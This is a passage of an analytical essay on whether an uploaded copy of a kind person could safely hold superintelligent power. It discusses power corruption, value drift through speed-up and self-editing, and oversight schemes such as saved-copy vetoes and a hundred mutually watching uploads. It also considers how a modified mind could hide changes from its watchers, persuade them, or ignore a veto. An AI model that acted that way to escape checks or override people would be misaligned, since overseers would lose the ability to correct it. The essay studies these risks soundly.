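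All the games test whether people will take money, which a superintelligent copy of Alice would not need. The disaster feared in *3. Uploading* is a ruler who overrides people for their own good. Research on how powerful people treat advice comes closer to this. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, a 2013 paper on ethics in organisations, proposed that power makes people more focused on themselves, and so more likely to follow their own preferences and ignore social influence, whether good or bad. If so, Alice's copy would resist a corrupt adviser, but also a friend who says that the new policy on diets has gone too far.

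It is also hard to generalize from such small stakes. Leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned about $16 for 15 minutes, and those in the second earned about $59. Perhaps people who betray a classmate for a few dollars would do far worse to gain the whole world. Or perhaps they took the money because it hardly mattered, and would take more care if lives depended on them.

### Have any dictators been benevolent?

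Dictators provide evidence from cases with much higher stakes. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, searched the growth records of 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 for benevolent autocrats. They counted every leader of a country that fell short of full democracy as an autocrat, which gave them 617 autocrats among 1,268 leaders. If leaders had no effect on growth, about 2.5% of the autocrats would by chance have presided over growth well above the average for all countries and years. The actual figure was 3.3%, which is too close to chance to mean much. But 6.8% had presided over unusually bad growth, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

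Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after each apparently successful autocrat came to power. Growth was no faster in the next five or ten years than before, so most of these rulers seem to have inherited a boom. But growth fell significantly after the apparently harmful autocrats took over, so their poor records can't be put down to a slump they inherited.

These counts begin by crediting each leader with all the growth during their time in office, a method Rizio and Skali themselves call naive. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, concluded that average growth during a leader's tenure is largely useless for measuring what the leader contributed. They found that few leaders of any kind had a measurable effect, and autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have one. The comparison of growth before and after a leader arrives avoids some of this problem, so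 it deserves more weight than the counts.

Growth is a poor measure of kindness. A selfish ruler may promote it because he owns much of the economy, which is why Rizio and Skali treat their count as an upper limit on the number of benevolent autocrats. But it is an upper limit only if kindness shows up as growth. A kind ruler might have spent the money on clinics or clean rivers instead, and would then be missing from the list. Rizio and Skali call Lee Kuan Yew, whom the optimist cites, a prime example of an autocrat credited with good results, but Singapore's economy doesn't show whether he stayed humble.

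The cruel cases are easier to recognise. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 32 years. He amassed about $5 billion while his people grew poorer, and imprisoned whomever he liked, often on charges of corruption. Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who crowned himself emperor of Central Africa, had schoolchildren killed for protesting against uniforms made by his wife's company. Mao Zedong is a more useful warning for Alice's friends, because Rizio and Skali use him to show that unchecked power can be disastrous even when the ruler isn't looting the country. Nobody could veto his Great Leap Forward, a drive to transform China's economy that led to famine.

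Real dictators are also less free than an upload would be. Easterly and Pennings point out in *Leader Value Added* that autocrats usually need supporters, who must judge whether to keep them. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Besley and Kudamatsu in which an elite can remove its leader, and growth is good when the leader fails to weaken that power. The ruler in that model serves the country because he is afraid of losing his job. Some of history's better dictators may therefore have governed well because they feared removal, a fear that a superintelligent upload would not have. If so, the historical record would make us too optimistic about how Alice's copy would behave.

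But rulers also do a lot of harm because they fear being overthrown. Dictators jail rivals, pay off generals and start rumours about enemies to protect themselves. An upload that nobody could overthrow would not have that reason to hurt anyone, and could let people criticise it without putting itself at risk. We can't tell from history which effect is larger, because every human ruler could be overthrown.

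### Changed, revealed or attracted

The claim that power corrupts could refer to several processes, which have different implications for Alice. One is that power changes people. If so, her forty years of decency would offer little protection against the effects of her new position. This account fits the findings that Swiss leaders kept their promises less often after gaining power and that leaders with more followers showed weaker moral reasoning. If power does change people, choosing someone better than Alice would only delay the trouble, so her makers would have to limit what the copy could do or have others, perhaps other uploads, check it.

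Power may instead reveal what was already there. Most of us have few chances to take what we want without consequences, so even our friends may not know what we would do. If Alice is kind all the way through, power would let her be kinder. The study of moral identity supports this, and so does the finding that leaders took more when cheating paid better. If so, choosing the right person is worthwhile but very difficult. Nearly all the Swiss students said that a responsible leader would not be selfish. Yet more than half of those who said so and then became leaders were selfish at least once in the last ten rounds, even without any extra power.

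The third account is that power attracts the wrong people. Bendahan and colleagues raise this possibility, which is one reason they appointed leaders at random. It can't be the whole explanation, because the leaders in these games had not sought the role and a large share of them still took the money. If it were, we could learn nothing about Alice from dictators, provided that she had never wanted to rule and someone else had chosen her. It may still explain much of the difference between dictators and ordinary people.

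There is also reason to be wary of people who volunteer to be uploaded. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave personality questionnaires to 1,007 adults, then had them read a story about a scientist who copies his brain into a computer, leaving his body lifeless. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a taste for manipulating others, were more likely to approve, but people who scored high on psychopathy were not. This only hints at who would volunteer, because people can approve of what a fictional scientist does without wanting to be uploaded themselves.

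An uploading project could refuse volunteers and look for people who don't want power. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment that could help find them. Subjects can pay for power over a partner's earnings, and the experimenter records how much they spend and how often they buy power and then don't use it. But the people who run the project and choose whom to copy would have sought their own positions, so if power attracts the wrong people, some of them may be making that choice.

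The evidence doesn't settle how much each process contributes, but because leaders were appointed at random, it rules out the idea that only ambitious people go bad. Of the 67 leaders who had rejected the selfish option before they gained power, 13 never chose it in the last ten rounds. They are the most encouraging people in these experiments, and a careful selector would want someone like them. An honesty questionnaire would help a little, since it predicted how leaders behaved at first. It would be better to know how Alice behaves when she is sure that nobody will ever find out, but her friends can't have seen that.

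Alice's makers could test this by placing an early copy of her in a simulated world where it seemed to have total power. They might learn more from ten minutes of watching it than from forty years of friendship with her. But the copy would remember being Alice, and Alice would know that her makers might do this. If the copy suspected a test, it would again have reason to think it might get caught.

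## Would the copy's values last through speed-up, long isolation and self-modification?

Even if power did not corrupt Alice's copy, and it stayed modest and listened to people who could not stop it, it could still turn into someone Alice would not recognise. This could happen through value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self might not endorse. Drift happens even to people with no power. The copy would be more exposed to it than any human, because it could live far longer, spend most of that time alone, split into many copies and rewrite its own mind.

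### Running faster than everyone else

At 10,000 times human speed, the copy would live through 10,000 years in one calendar year. In about four and a half days, it would have lived longer than the longest human life on record, 122 years. A colleague's ten-second remark would last nearly 28 hours for the copy.

Nobody knows what so much time would do to a person's values. In an online exchange about uploading, one participant doubted that he still shared the values he had held ten years earlier, so he expected a fast copy of himself to diverge quickly. The other replied that minds settle down after childhood, and that he still wanted to play with swords, as he had at four or five. Psychological research gives each of them some support. When people retake a personality test after several years, their scores agree more closely in middle age than in youth. But adults of all ages tend to say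 that they have changed a lot in the past decade and will change little in the next, which suggests that they underestimate how much they will change.

This research covers decades, and over decades two different kinds of drift look much the same. In the first, something keeps pulling Alice's values back, so they stay within limits and extra time would matter little. In the second, each year moves her values in a random direction and nothing pulls them back, so their typical distance from where they began would grow with the square root of time. Ten thousand years is 250 times as long as forty, so under random drift the copy would typically end up about 16 times as far from its starting point as forty years of adult life would take it. If the yearly changes all went in the same direction, it would end up 250 times as far.

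Friends, families and jobs may pull ordinary people back, and a copy running at this speed would have lost touch with all of them. Its human memory also might not hold 10,000 years of experience, so it could forget most of the life in which Alice's friends came to trust her.

### Long isolation

Prisoners who spend months in solitary confinement often become anxious or depressed, and some hallucinate. They are a poor guide to the copy, because they are confined against their will and many were unwell beforehand. Religious hermits have chosen solitude for years, and some seem to have thrived on it. The copy would also have books, work and a comfortable virtual home. But the prisoners' cases show that isolation can damage a mind within months. At 10,000 times human speed, the copy would live through three months in 13 minutes, so it might lose its judgement while its operators were briefly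 away.

Company would help with isolation, as long as the companions ran as fast as the copy. Humans lived in small bands for most of their history, so a few dozen companions might be enough. But running a hundred people at 100 times human speed takes about as much computing power as running Alice alone at 10,000 times, so with a fixed amount of computing power, adding companions would slow everyone down. The copy could instead talk to ordinary people by pausing between their sentences, but every pause would give up some of the speed that made it useful. Company also mainly protects sanity. A hundred people who live apart from everyone else for thousands of years could all stay sane and still develop values that would appal the people who sent them.

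### Copies that grow apart

The thousand copies in the original thought experiment would agree about everything at first. Then one might spend a century on vaccines while another read crime reports, and they might come to disagree about how much freedom people should have. By then, Alice's friends could vouch only for the person she was before she was copied.

Engineers could keep the copies' values from drifting by restarting them from a saved state. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how they might save one state of an upload, examine it with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and then make any number of duplicates from it. Each duplicate would work for a limited time, consent to deletion and be replaced by a fresh one before its values had time to drift.

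Alice might not consent. Shulman mentions a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Someone in the first group might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

A copy restarted every day also can't work on anything that takes a year to understand, so Shulman allows for saving a new state after a copy has learned something useful. But then the saved state changes from one version to the next, and its values can drift again, though more slowly. Restarting preserves faults as reliably as virtues. Shulman notes that a police force of identical copies could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism", depending on whose mind the engineers had saved.

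### Editing a mind, one small step at a time

Edits could change the copy much faster than experience would. Shulman suggests that engineers could alter an emulation to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. He expects most such changes to leave the mind impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Since copies are easy to make, the engineers could try different changes on thousands of them, use the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

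Cleverness is much easier to measure than kindness, so if an edit made the copy better at mathematics and slightly less troubled by other people's pain, the engineers would probably keep it. After many such edits, the copy might be brilliant, still enjoy human company and still want to be in charge, but have lost its compassion. Humanity might survive under such a ruler in conditions so bad that people would rather have died out. The copy might become clever enough to see how to improve itself without further drift before it had drifted far, but competition would make that less likely. Shulman warns that if some edits raised output at the risk of insanity or changed values, rival groups of uploads might all have to adopt them or be outcompeted.

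Even if Alice's copy had no competitors and approved every edit itself with great care, it could still go badly wrong. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates why. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then somebody offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he takes it.

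Alexander supposes that Gandhi would be content to go down to 95% and no further. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so 90% seems acceptable to him. If each Gandhi accepts a successor five points worse, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi, which the original Gandhi would have given anything to prevent.

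Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence. It is arbitrary, but it works because everyone involved treats it as special. A stricter reply is that Gandhi should treat the first pill as a decision to take them all. That would keep him safe, but he would give up $5 million that he could have taken without much harm, and the same rule would stop Alice's copy from ever becoming cleverer.

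Saving an early version of the copy could protect its values better than an oath. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that brain emulation would let people preserve entire minds and ask them what they think about later choices. The engineers could save Alice's copy on its first day, wake a duplicate of that saved version after every few edits and let it veto the next one. None of the edits would have changed the duplicate's values. But somebody else would have to control the saved version, because a superintelligence that nobody could stop would be able to ignore the veto or choose what the duplicate got to hear.

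### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose that the copy makes 1,000 modifications to itself, and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful change that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such change is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If new checks catch nine in ten of these changes in time to reverse them, the risk per modification falls to 0.01%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

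Nobody knows the real risk per modification, so these figures only show how small risks add up. They also assume that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because the same mind would plan every modification with the same methods. There might instead be a 10% chance that its methods are flawed in a way that gives every modification a 1% chance of harm, and a 90% chance that they are perfect. The average risk per modification would still be 0.1%, but the chance of any harm would fall from 63% to about 10%. When harm did occur, though, the copy would suffer about ten harmful changes instead of one or two, and each might make it worse at noticing the next.

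The number of modifications matters as much as the checks. A copy that changed itself once a month by its own clock would make 120,000 changes in a calendar year at 10,000 times human speed. Even with the better checks, about 12 of them would be harmful on average. Checks that catch nine in ten harmful changes allow ten times as many changes for the same total risk, but if the changes never stop, the risk of each one has to keep falling to limit the total.

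### A hundred paranoid uploads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about AI, has some hope for a version of this process with many watchers. In a debate held by the Human+ AI Project on 9 January 2026, he reportedly said that a hundred "extremely paranoid" human uploads could modify one of their number, observe the changes and carefully work their way up to superintelligence, or might at least become clever enough to solve the alignment problem. This account comes from Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who watched the recording, does not mention the scheme and describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about people augmenting their brains or merging with AI. His doubts may have been mainly about merging, since he had said in an earlier interview that making people smarter has a chance of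 going right.

The scheme deals with Gandhi's problem, because the 99 uploads who judge each change have not undergone it. It also allows long observation of each change, if the uploads run fast enough. If the watchers observed each modified colleague for ten years before going on, 1,000 modifications would take 10,000 years of their time, which is one calendar year at 10,000 times human speed. But one recent assessment gives five times human speed as the likely limit for a detailed emulation. At that speed, the process would take 2,000 calendar years, and the rest of the world would have to hold off building superintelligence throughout.

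The watchers would also live through those 10,000 years, so they could drift too, and if they drifted together, none of them would notice. They could restart themselves from saved states, as Shulman suggests, but they would then forget what they had learned from earlier modifications unless they left good notes. If they adopted each approved change themselves, they would be comparing the next candidate with their already altered selves, and small changes could add up, as on Gandhi's slope. They would do better to compare every candidate with the unmodified original.

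Even unaltered watchers might miss some changes. As with Alice and her friends, decades of good behaviour among 99 suspicious equals would not show how a modified upload would act without them. If it had become much cleverer than the others, it might hide a change or persuade them that the change was an improvement. A hundred people chosen for their paranoia might also share a blind spot. If they were all rather cold, for example, they might not notice that a colleague had grown colder.

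Yudkowsky prefers humans to AI because many people start out friendly, and because with people "you can tell whether or not you've successfully made them smarter". Stellar Moments takes him to mean that one could also check whether the friendliness had survived. That is a much stronger claim than the words it quotes from him, and kindness is hard to score, which counts against the claim.

It might also be hard to find a hundred such people. Since the scan would probably destroy the brain, the first volunteers may be unusually tolerant of risk. Those who agreed to experiment on their own copies would have to accept making many damaged minds, and cautious people would tend to refuse. One suggested answer is to scan the preserved brains of people who have died. They could have asked before death to go first because they worried about the risks.

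Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the debate, argued that layers of imperfect safeguards might make AI safe enough, though he conceded that the layers would eventually fail. The same holds for the hundred uploads. If a second check missed one harmful change in ten, independently of the first, the risk over 1,000 modifications would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. The second check would add nothing if it missed the same changes as the first.

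### Disaster without bad values

Some critics of uploading warn that a copy could kill everyone by accident even if its values never drifted. One imagined a copy doing so with a physics experiment that had an unexpected result, after millions of years of its own time. The same critic imagined it uploading everybody into a hive mind because its calculations favoured this and because it found talking to people boring at one word per week. To hear speech that slowly, the copy would have to run about one and a half million times faster than a human, so a million years of its time would pass in eight months.

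Only the physics experiment is really an accident. Creating the hive mind is a deliberate decision to override what people want, made by someone who has lost patience with them. A copy that still had Alice's respect for other people would presumably ask first. So the hive mind is better evidence that a copy's values could drift than that disaster could happen without bad values.

The argument from accidents rests on the same arithmetic as the argument from drift. If the copy has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally destroying humanity in each year it experiences, the chance that it does so within a million such years is again about 63%. The critics add that even the cleverest people make mistakes, and that humanity survives today's mistakes only because nobody has the power to rearrange the solar system.

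But if a more capable mind is better at foreseeing accidents, as their opponents say, the yearly risk need not stay the same. Suppose that the copy has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity in its first century, and that the chance halves in each later century as it learns. The total risk would never exceed 0.2%. I think this is a good reply for familiar dangers, which a careful mind could learn to avoid. It is weaker for experiments that nobody has tried before, since the copy can't learn from a mistake that destroys everyone. Alice's copy could avoid such experiments, or run them far from anyone they might hurt.

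The copy need not run for a million years if it is only a stopgap, as Salamon suggested. Without the copy, humanity would still face a yearly risk from wars and pandemics, which the copy might reduce. The accident argument is strongest against leaving one mind in charge indefinitely.

### Is change a loss?

If Alice's copy changed over thousands of years, the change might be an improvement. In the online exchange about uploading, the man who still liked swords said that people usually endorse the way their values change. He also felt protective of who he had been 10 or 15 years earlier, and could not imagine hating his past self enough to let anyone kill him.

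The other participant gave this endorsement little weight. He guessed that about 70% of it is a tautology, because we judge our old values by the ones we hold now, and that another 20% is rationalisation, which makes our past choices seem more consistent than they were. Only about 10% reflects what he considered the real test, whether the earlier self would have agreed that the later values were better. He could easily imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years, that he would find horrifying and no longer think of as himself.

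The percentages are guesses, but the underlying point is sound. The copy's approval of its own changes is very weak evidence that they were good, since the Gandhi who is killing people in Delhi may approve of his changes too. The engineers could instead wake the version they saved on the first day and ask whether it approves, which nobody can do with a biological person's earlier self.

The saved copy's disapproval wouldn't settle the matter either. At twenty, Alice may have seen nothing wrong with a joke that she now thinks cruel, and may have called anyone who objected a prig. Restoring the values she held then would have undone one of her better changes. It would be fairer to tell the saved copy what the later one had learned, give it time to think and ask again. If it changed its mind for reasons it could explain, the change in values would look more like learning than damage. If it was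 still horrified after hearing everything, the engineers should reverse the change.

The engineers could also repeat the process with several duplicates of the saved copy, giving each the same facts in a different order. The more the duplicates' final values differed, the more chance would have affected the result. But even if they agreed, they might all be repeating a mistake that Alice was always going to make. Even the most careful reflection might therefore lead a good person to values that other people would not want.

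## Would one good person's values, fully thought through, be good for everyone else?

Suppose Alice's copy has stayed kind with nobody to check it, its values have not drifted, and it has had centuries to think. It acts on its values on reflection, meaning what a person would care about after long, well-informed and careful thought. Her neighbour Bob has not had that time to think, but he has to live in the world the copy makes.

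Today the differences between Alice's and Bob's values hardly matter. She may think that only happiness counts while he thinks that only God's will does, but they both visit a sick friend. These small differences could become enormous if one of them had the power to rearrange the solar system.

### From fragile values to trusting nobody

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile: a powerful mind with almost the right values could still produce a worthless future. A mind that lacked only our boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* points out that his examples all leave out a whole dimension of value, but he concludes more broadly that any future not shaped by values reliably inherited from humans will contain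 almost nothing of worth.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's warning about AI shouldn't apply to people as well. He begins with the best argument he can find that value is fragile, called extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can agree about every familiar choice but disagree about the far larger range of options open to someone with vast power. The future that scores highest by Alice's values may then be no better for Bob than a random arrangement of matter, and most such arrangements contain nobody.

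Carlsmith then supposes, as Yudkowsky does, that somebody or something will eventually have this much power and use it fully. The reasoning so far applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy all value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would see the other's universe as mostly wasted.

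If that is right, most people are "paperclippers" to one another, after the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Bob could trust only himself. But his values might change when he reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, so he couldn't trust next week's Bob either. Only Bob at this very moment should rule the universe, and that moment would pass before he could act on the conclusion.

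Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it. He presents it as where several common assumptions lead if nobody qualifies them, and he thinks all of them are open to question. They include that nearly all sufficiently intelligent agents seek power, that someone will push the future very hard in one direction, that small differences in values are ruinous under that pressure, and that nothing constrains where ethical reflection leads. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. So he thinks many human rulers could meet the first two standards of a good outcome, and his doubts are mainly about the strictest, a future close to the best possible. *3. Uploading* is gloomier, and its author has said that almost every human, the author included, is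 a paperclipper to the rest.

A commenter objected that if it were bad for us to share the world with powerful beings whose values differ from ours, then ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, when in fact more people bring more trade and more inventions. Others replied that ordinary newcomers live in familiar conditions, where people's interests overlap a good deal. For example, nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air. I think the objection works against fearing other people in general, but Carlsmith had in mind the special case of Alice's copy, which could change even the air as it liked.

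### Choosing the best of a million futures

A toy calculation shows when small differences in values are harmless and when they are ruinous. Suppose that the copy scores a million possible futures by Alice's values and picks the highest. Bob's scores for the same futures have a correlation of 0.9 with hers, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On average, the highest of a million such scores lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so Bob's score for Alice's pick will on average be

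0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.4

standard deviations above the mean. If he had chosen for himself, he would have got 4.86. He has lost a tenth of what he could have had, and he is far better off than he would be with a random future.

Giving the copy more options doesn't hurt Bob either. With a trillion futures to choose from, Alice's pick would be worth about 6.4 to Bob, compared with 7.1 for his own pick. In this version, slightly different values lead to a slightly worse future, however many futures the copy considers.

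The result depends on the disagreements between Alice and Bob following a bell curve. Alice's score for a future is Bob's score plus a disagreement, which may be positive or negative. Suppose the disagreements have the same overall spread, so that the correlation is still 0.9, but follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few are enormous. With one standard choice (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the largest disagreement among a million futures is typically about 30 standard deviations of Bob's scores, while Bob's favorite future is less than 5 standard deviations above his mean. The copy will almost certainly pick a future that Alice loves for reasons Bob doesn't care about. On average, it will be only about 0.1 standard deviations better for Bob than the mean, which is hardly better than a random draw. Bob would do much better if the copy looked at only a thousand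 futures, because they would probably include no disagreement that large.

Alice and Bob could also agree about some kinds of future but not others. Suppose that their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across a million familiar futures but are unrelated across 99 million strange ones. The copy's favourite will be a strange one 99 times in 100, and on average it will be about 0.05 standard deviations above the mean for Bob. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that strange futures are as good for him on average as familiar ones.

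A high correlation in everyday life therefore can't reassure Bob. He would be safe if he knew that Alice's score never differed from his by more than some small amount ε, for any future at all. Write A for her scores and B for his, a for her favourite future and b for his. Then

B(a) ≥ A(a) − ε ≥ A(b) − ε ≥ B(b) − 2ε,

so her choice can cost him at most 2ε, however many futures the copy considers. The trouble comes only if their values are far apart somewhere, and the copy is able to reach that place.

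Nobody has measured which of these cases describes people. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. Under all of them, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might require singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. That suggests the agreement breaks down in strange situations. But Alexander is talking about theories, and Alice would probably give up her theory if she found that it recommended the rats. People may use moral theories mostly to explain feelings they already have, in which case their feelings could stay more alike than their theories do.

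The amount of power matters too. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that every slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous if someone pursues it hard enough. The second is that there is a single level of effort at which every wrong goal is dangerous. If only the first is true, Alice's copy might never have nearly enough power for the differences between her values and Bob's to hurt him.

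### Alice's values mention Bob

Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, has questioned whether Yudkowsky's examples are typical of small errors. Human faces are fragile in the sense that a face without a nose looks terrible, but software trained to draw faces doesn't leave out the noses. A faithful copy of Alice has her boredom, her wish to live in the real world and everything else that Yudkowsky feared a programmer might forget. The difference between her values and Bob's is more like the difference between two ordinary faces than like a missing nose. This gives the copy an advantage over an AI whose goals somebody wrote down, but not a complete one, because Carlsmith's friends presumably get bored like everyone else and have still come to think that repeated bliss would be fine.

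The toy calculation also leaves out the most important fact about Alice, that she cares about Bob. Part of what she wants is for him to get what he wants. If she still wants that after centuries of thought, she can't rate a future that is terrible for Bob very highly, so the enormous disagreements never arise. She doesn't need to share his tastes. Imagine a town where everyone wants plenty of good food and doesn't care whether anyone else eats. The others would consider each of them a dreadful ruler, but they would all welcome a ruler who fed everybody.

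Looking after people would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so the copy could do it and still use the other galaxies for whatever Alice's philosophy recommends. Even a little concern for Bob would therefore do much to meet the first two standards, unless Alice's reflection ends in a theory that counts every atom used for him as a loss of possible bliss. A strict classical utilitarian might reach that conclusion, so even survival isn't guaranteed.

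Yudkowsky once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow-moving aliens whose society includes something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape. But Fridman would still want their society to be very different, and the aliens might regard his reforms as a conquest. An uploaded copy of a good person that ran much faster than us would be in much the same position.

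We have factory farms too, and they now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. If Alice's copy concluded that this was an atrocity, it could end factory farming in a week. Bob would still be alive and well fed, but the copy would have overruled him on a matter that he thinks is his own business. If the copy left him alone, the chickens would go on suffering. Alice's concern for Bob's wishes doesn't settle what the copy should do, because she also cares about the chickens, and what they want conflicts with what Bob wants.

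It is also unclear whether the copy should follow the wishes Bob has now or the ones he would have after much more thought. Bob wants to keep eating chicken, but if he thought about it for a thousand years he might be ashamed of that. A copy that followed those hypothetical wishes would make a future that is good by the standards of a Bob who doesn't exist, and the living Bob might see it as a tyrant.

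### The creatures in the computer game

Alice might also be kind to everyone she knows how to be kind to and still go wrong in situations nobody has faced before. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human values have the same problem with distribution shift as machine learning systems. An image classifier trained on a narrow range of pictures can make absurd mistakes on others. Our moral feelings also come from a narrow range of situations, and Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only under a small, hard-to-define set of conditions and often behave badly outside it.

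He gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves a species of creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first, or ever means to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures live in other copies of the game that will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same computer? Must the player make the creatures' lives happier than they would naturally be? Leaving the game on for ever isn't a safe choice either, because if shutting it down is fine, the computing power could have done more good elsewhere.

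Another reader answered Dai's questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes irreversibly destroying unique knowledge or experience. Under that principle, the player may stop the game after saving it, provided there is some chance of resuming it, and may delete identical duplicates if resources are short. Dai replied with a case in which two creatures live on separate, isolated computers, and one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other's experiences, so it loses no knowledge by destroying them, and the principle gives it no reason to refrain. The reader answered that the principle makes intuitive sense in many situations, including those Dai listed, but need not hold in every imaginable case. Alice's copy would have to know when the principle doesn't hold, and it would face some of Dai's questions as soon as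 its makers ran two copies of it on one machine.

Dai had written that moral and philosophical reflection is one of the safety mechanisms people are born with. The commenter cousin_it felt the opposite, that reflection is dangerous and leads people in all directions, and that gut feeling is the safety check. For example, if a grand theory implies that you should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, you feel in your gut that you shouldn't. Dai answered that nobody's gut feelings have been trained on the creatures in the game. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning how to do it better. He later suggested that gut feeling and reflection should each check the other.

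I think cousin_it is right about the cases that matter most for survival. The victims in those cases would be humans, and our feelings developed around other humans, so a copy of Alice that couldn't bring itself to kill people would be much safer than one that acted on its best theory. Dai is right about creatures in computers, because we may not feel strongly about them, or our feelings may depend on whether they have a face. Mistakes about these creatures would leave most of us unharmed, but they could make the future far worse than the best possible one, or even worse than no future at all if the creatures can suffer.

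Another researcher told Dai that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. People can notice when a situation is strange and stop to reason about it, and human reasoning has worked well in places very unlike the ones where it evolved. Dai accepted that patient discussion among friends might eventually reach the right answer. But some wrong arguments are very persuasive, and feeling and reasoning can fail in the same direction. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples. For this reason, he has suggested that an AI might defer to people living in safe, familiar surroundings, where they would seldom face such pressure.

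Dai's *Morality is Scary* (2021) draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to suggest that most people take up moral positions largely to win standing in a group, and that few earnestly try to work out what is right. If so, someone who thinks for longer may only become better at arguing that her own side is the good one. Alice was chosen for her kindness, which should help, but her friends can't easily tell whether she holds an opinion because she has thought about it or because they hold it.

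Evolution gives another reason for doubt. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values without giving us any reason to think they are correct. Parents' far greater concern for their own children than for other people's may be one such value. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. This doubt applies to a kind person too, since evolution shaped Alice's kindness as well as Bob's prejudices.

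### Would Alice and Bob agree in the end?

All these worries would shrink if thoughtful people ended up agreeing. Yudkowsky has written that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would choose a pill that made him care about others. If Bob would come to share Alice's considered values after enough thought, he would be wrong to resent her rule today.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on one person's values in this way. It starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would need to agree on a great deal to reach one of them. Some readers of early drafts believed that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of doing so, because the dictator would eventually work out what is good, come to want it and bring it about. Alice's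 friends have more or less the same hope for her copy, and Forethought thinks it very doubtful.

People with different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought's explanation is that these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying people's desires will both pay for a hospital. But once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may want to turn people into contented minds with hardly any desires, which the second would regard as a kind of death. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

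There has also been very little moral reflection so far, so even if people's values are similar now, we can't infer that they would still be similar after much more reflection. Two people who start in the same place will be close together after each walks ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. People who are looking for the same thing may set out in different directions and still end up in the same place, so the analogy fits them less well than people who wander at random.

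Moral progress might be a sign that people's values would converge if fully thought through. Over a few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. Forethought replies that we would think well of any process that led to our own views. It also points out that many of these gains came about because the people who had been wronged organised and protested. Chickens, people who don't exist yet, and artificial minds designed never to complain can't do that.

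Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual mistakes, but Forethought doesn't expect them to close the gap between the values people act on and the values they would reach after full reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. Alice probably would too, and few of her friends would like her better if she gave the money to the stranger.

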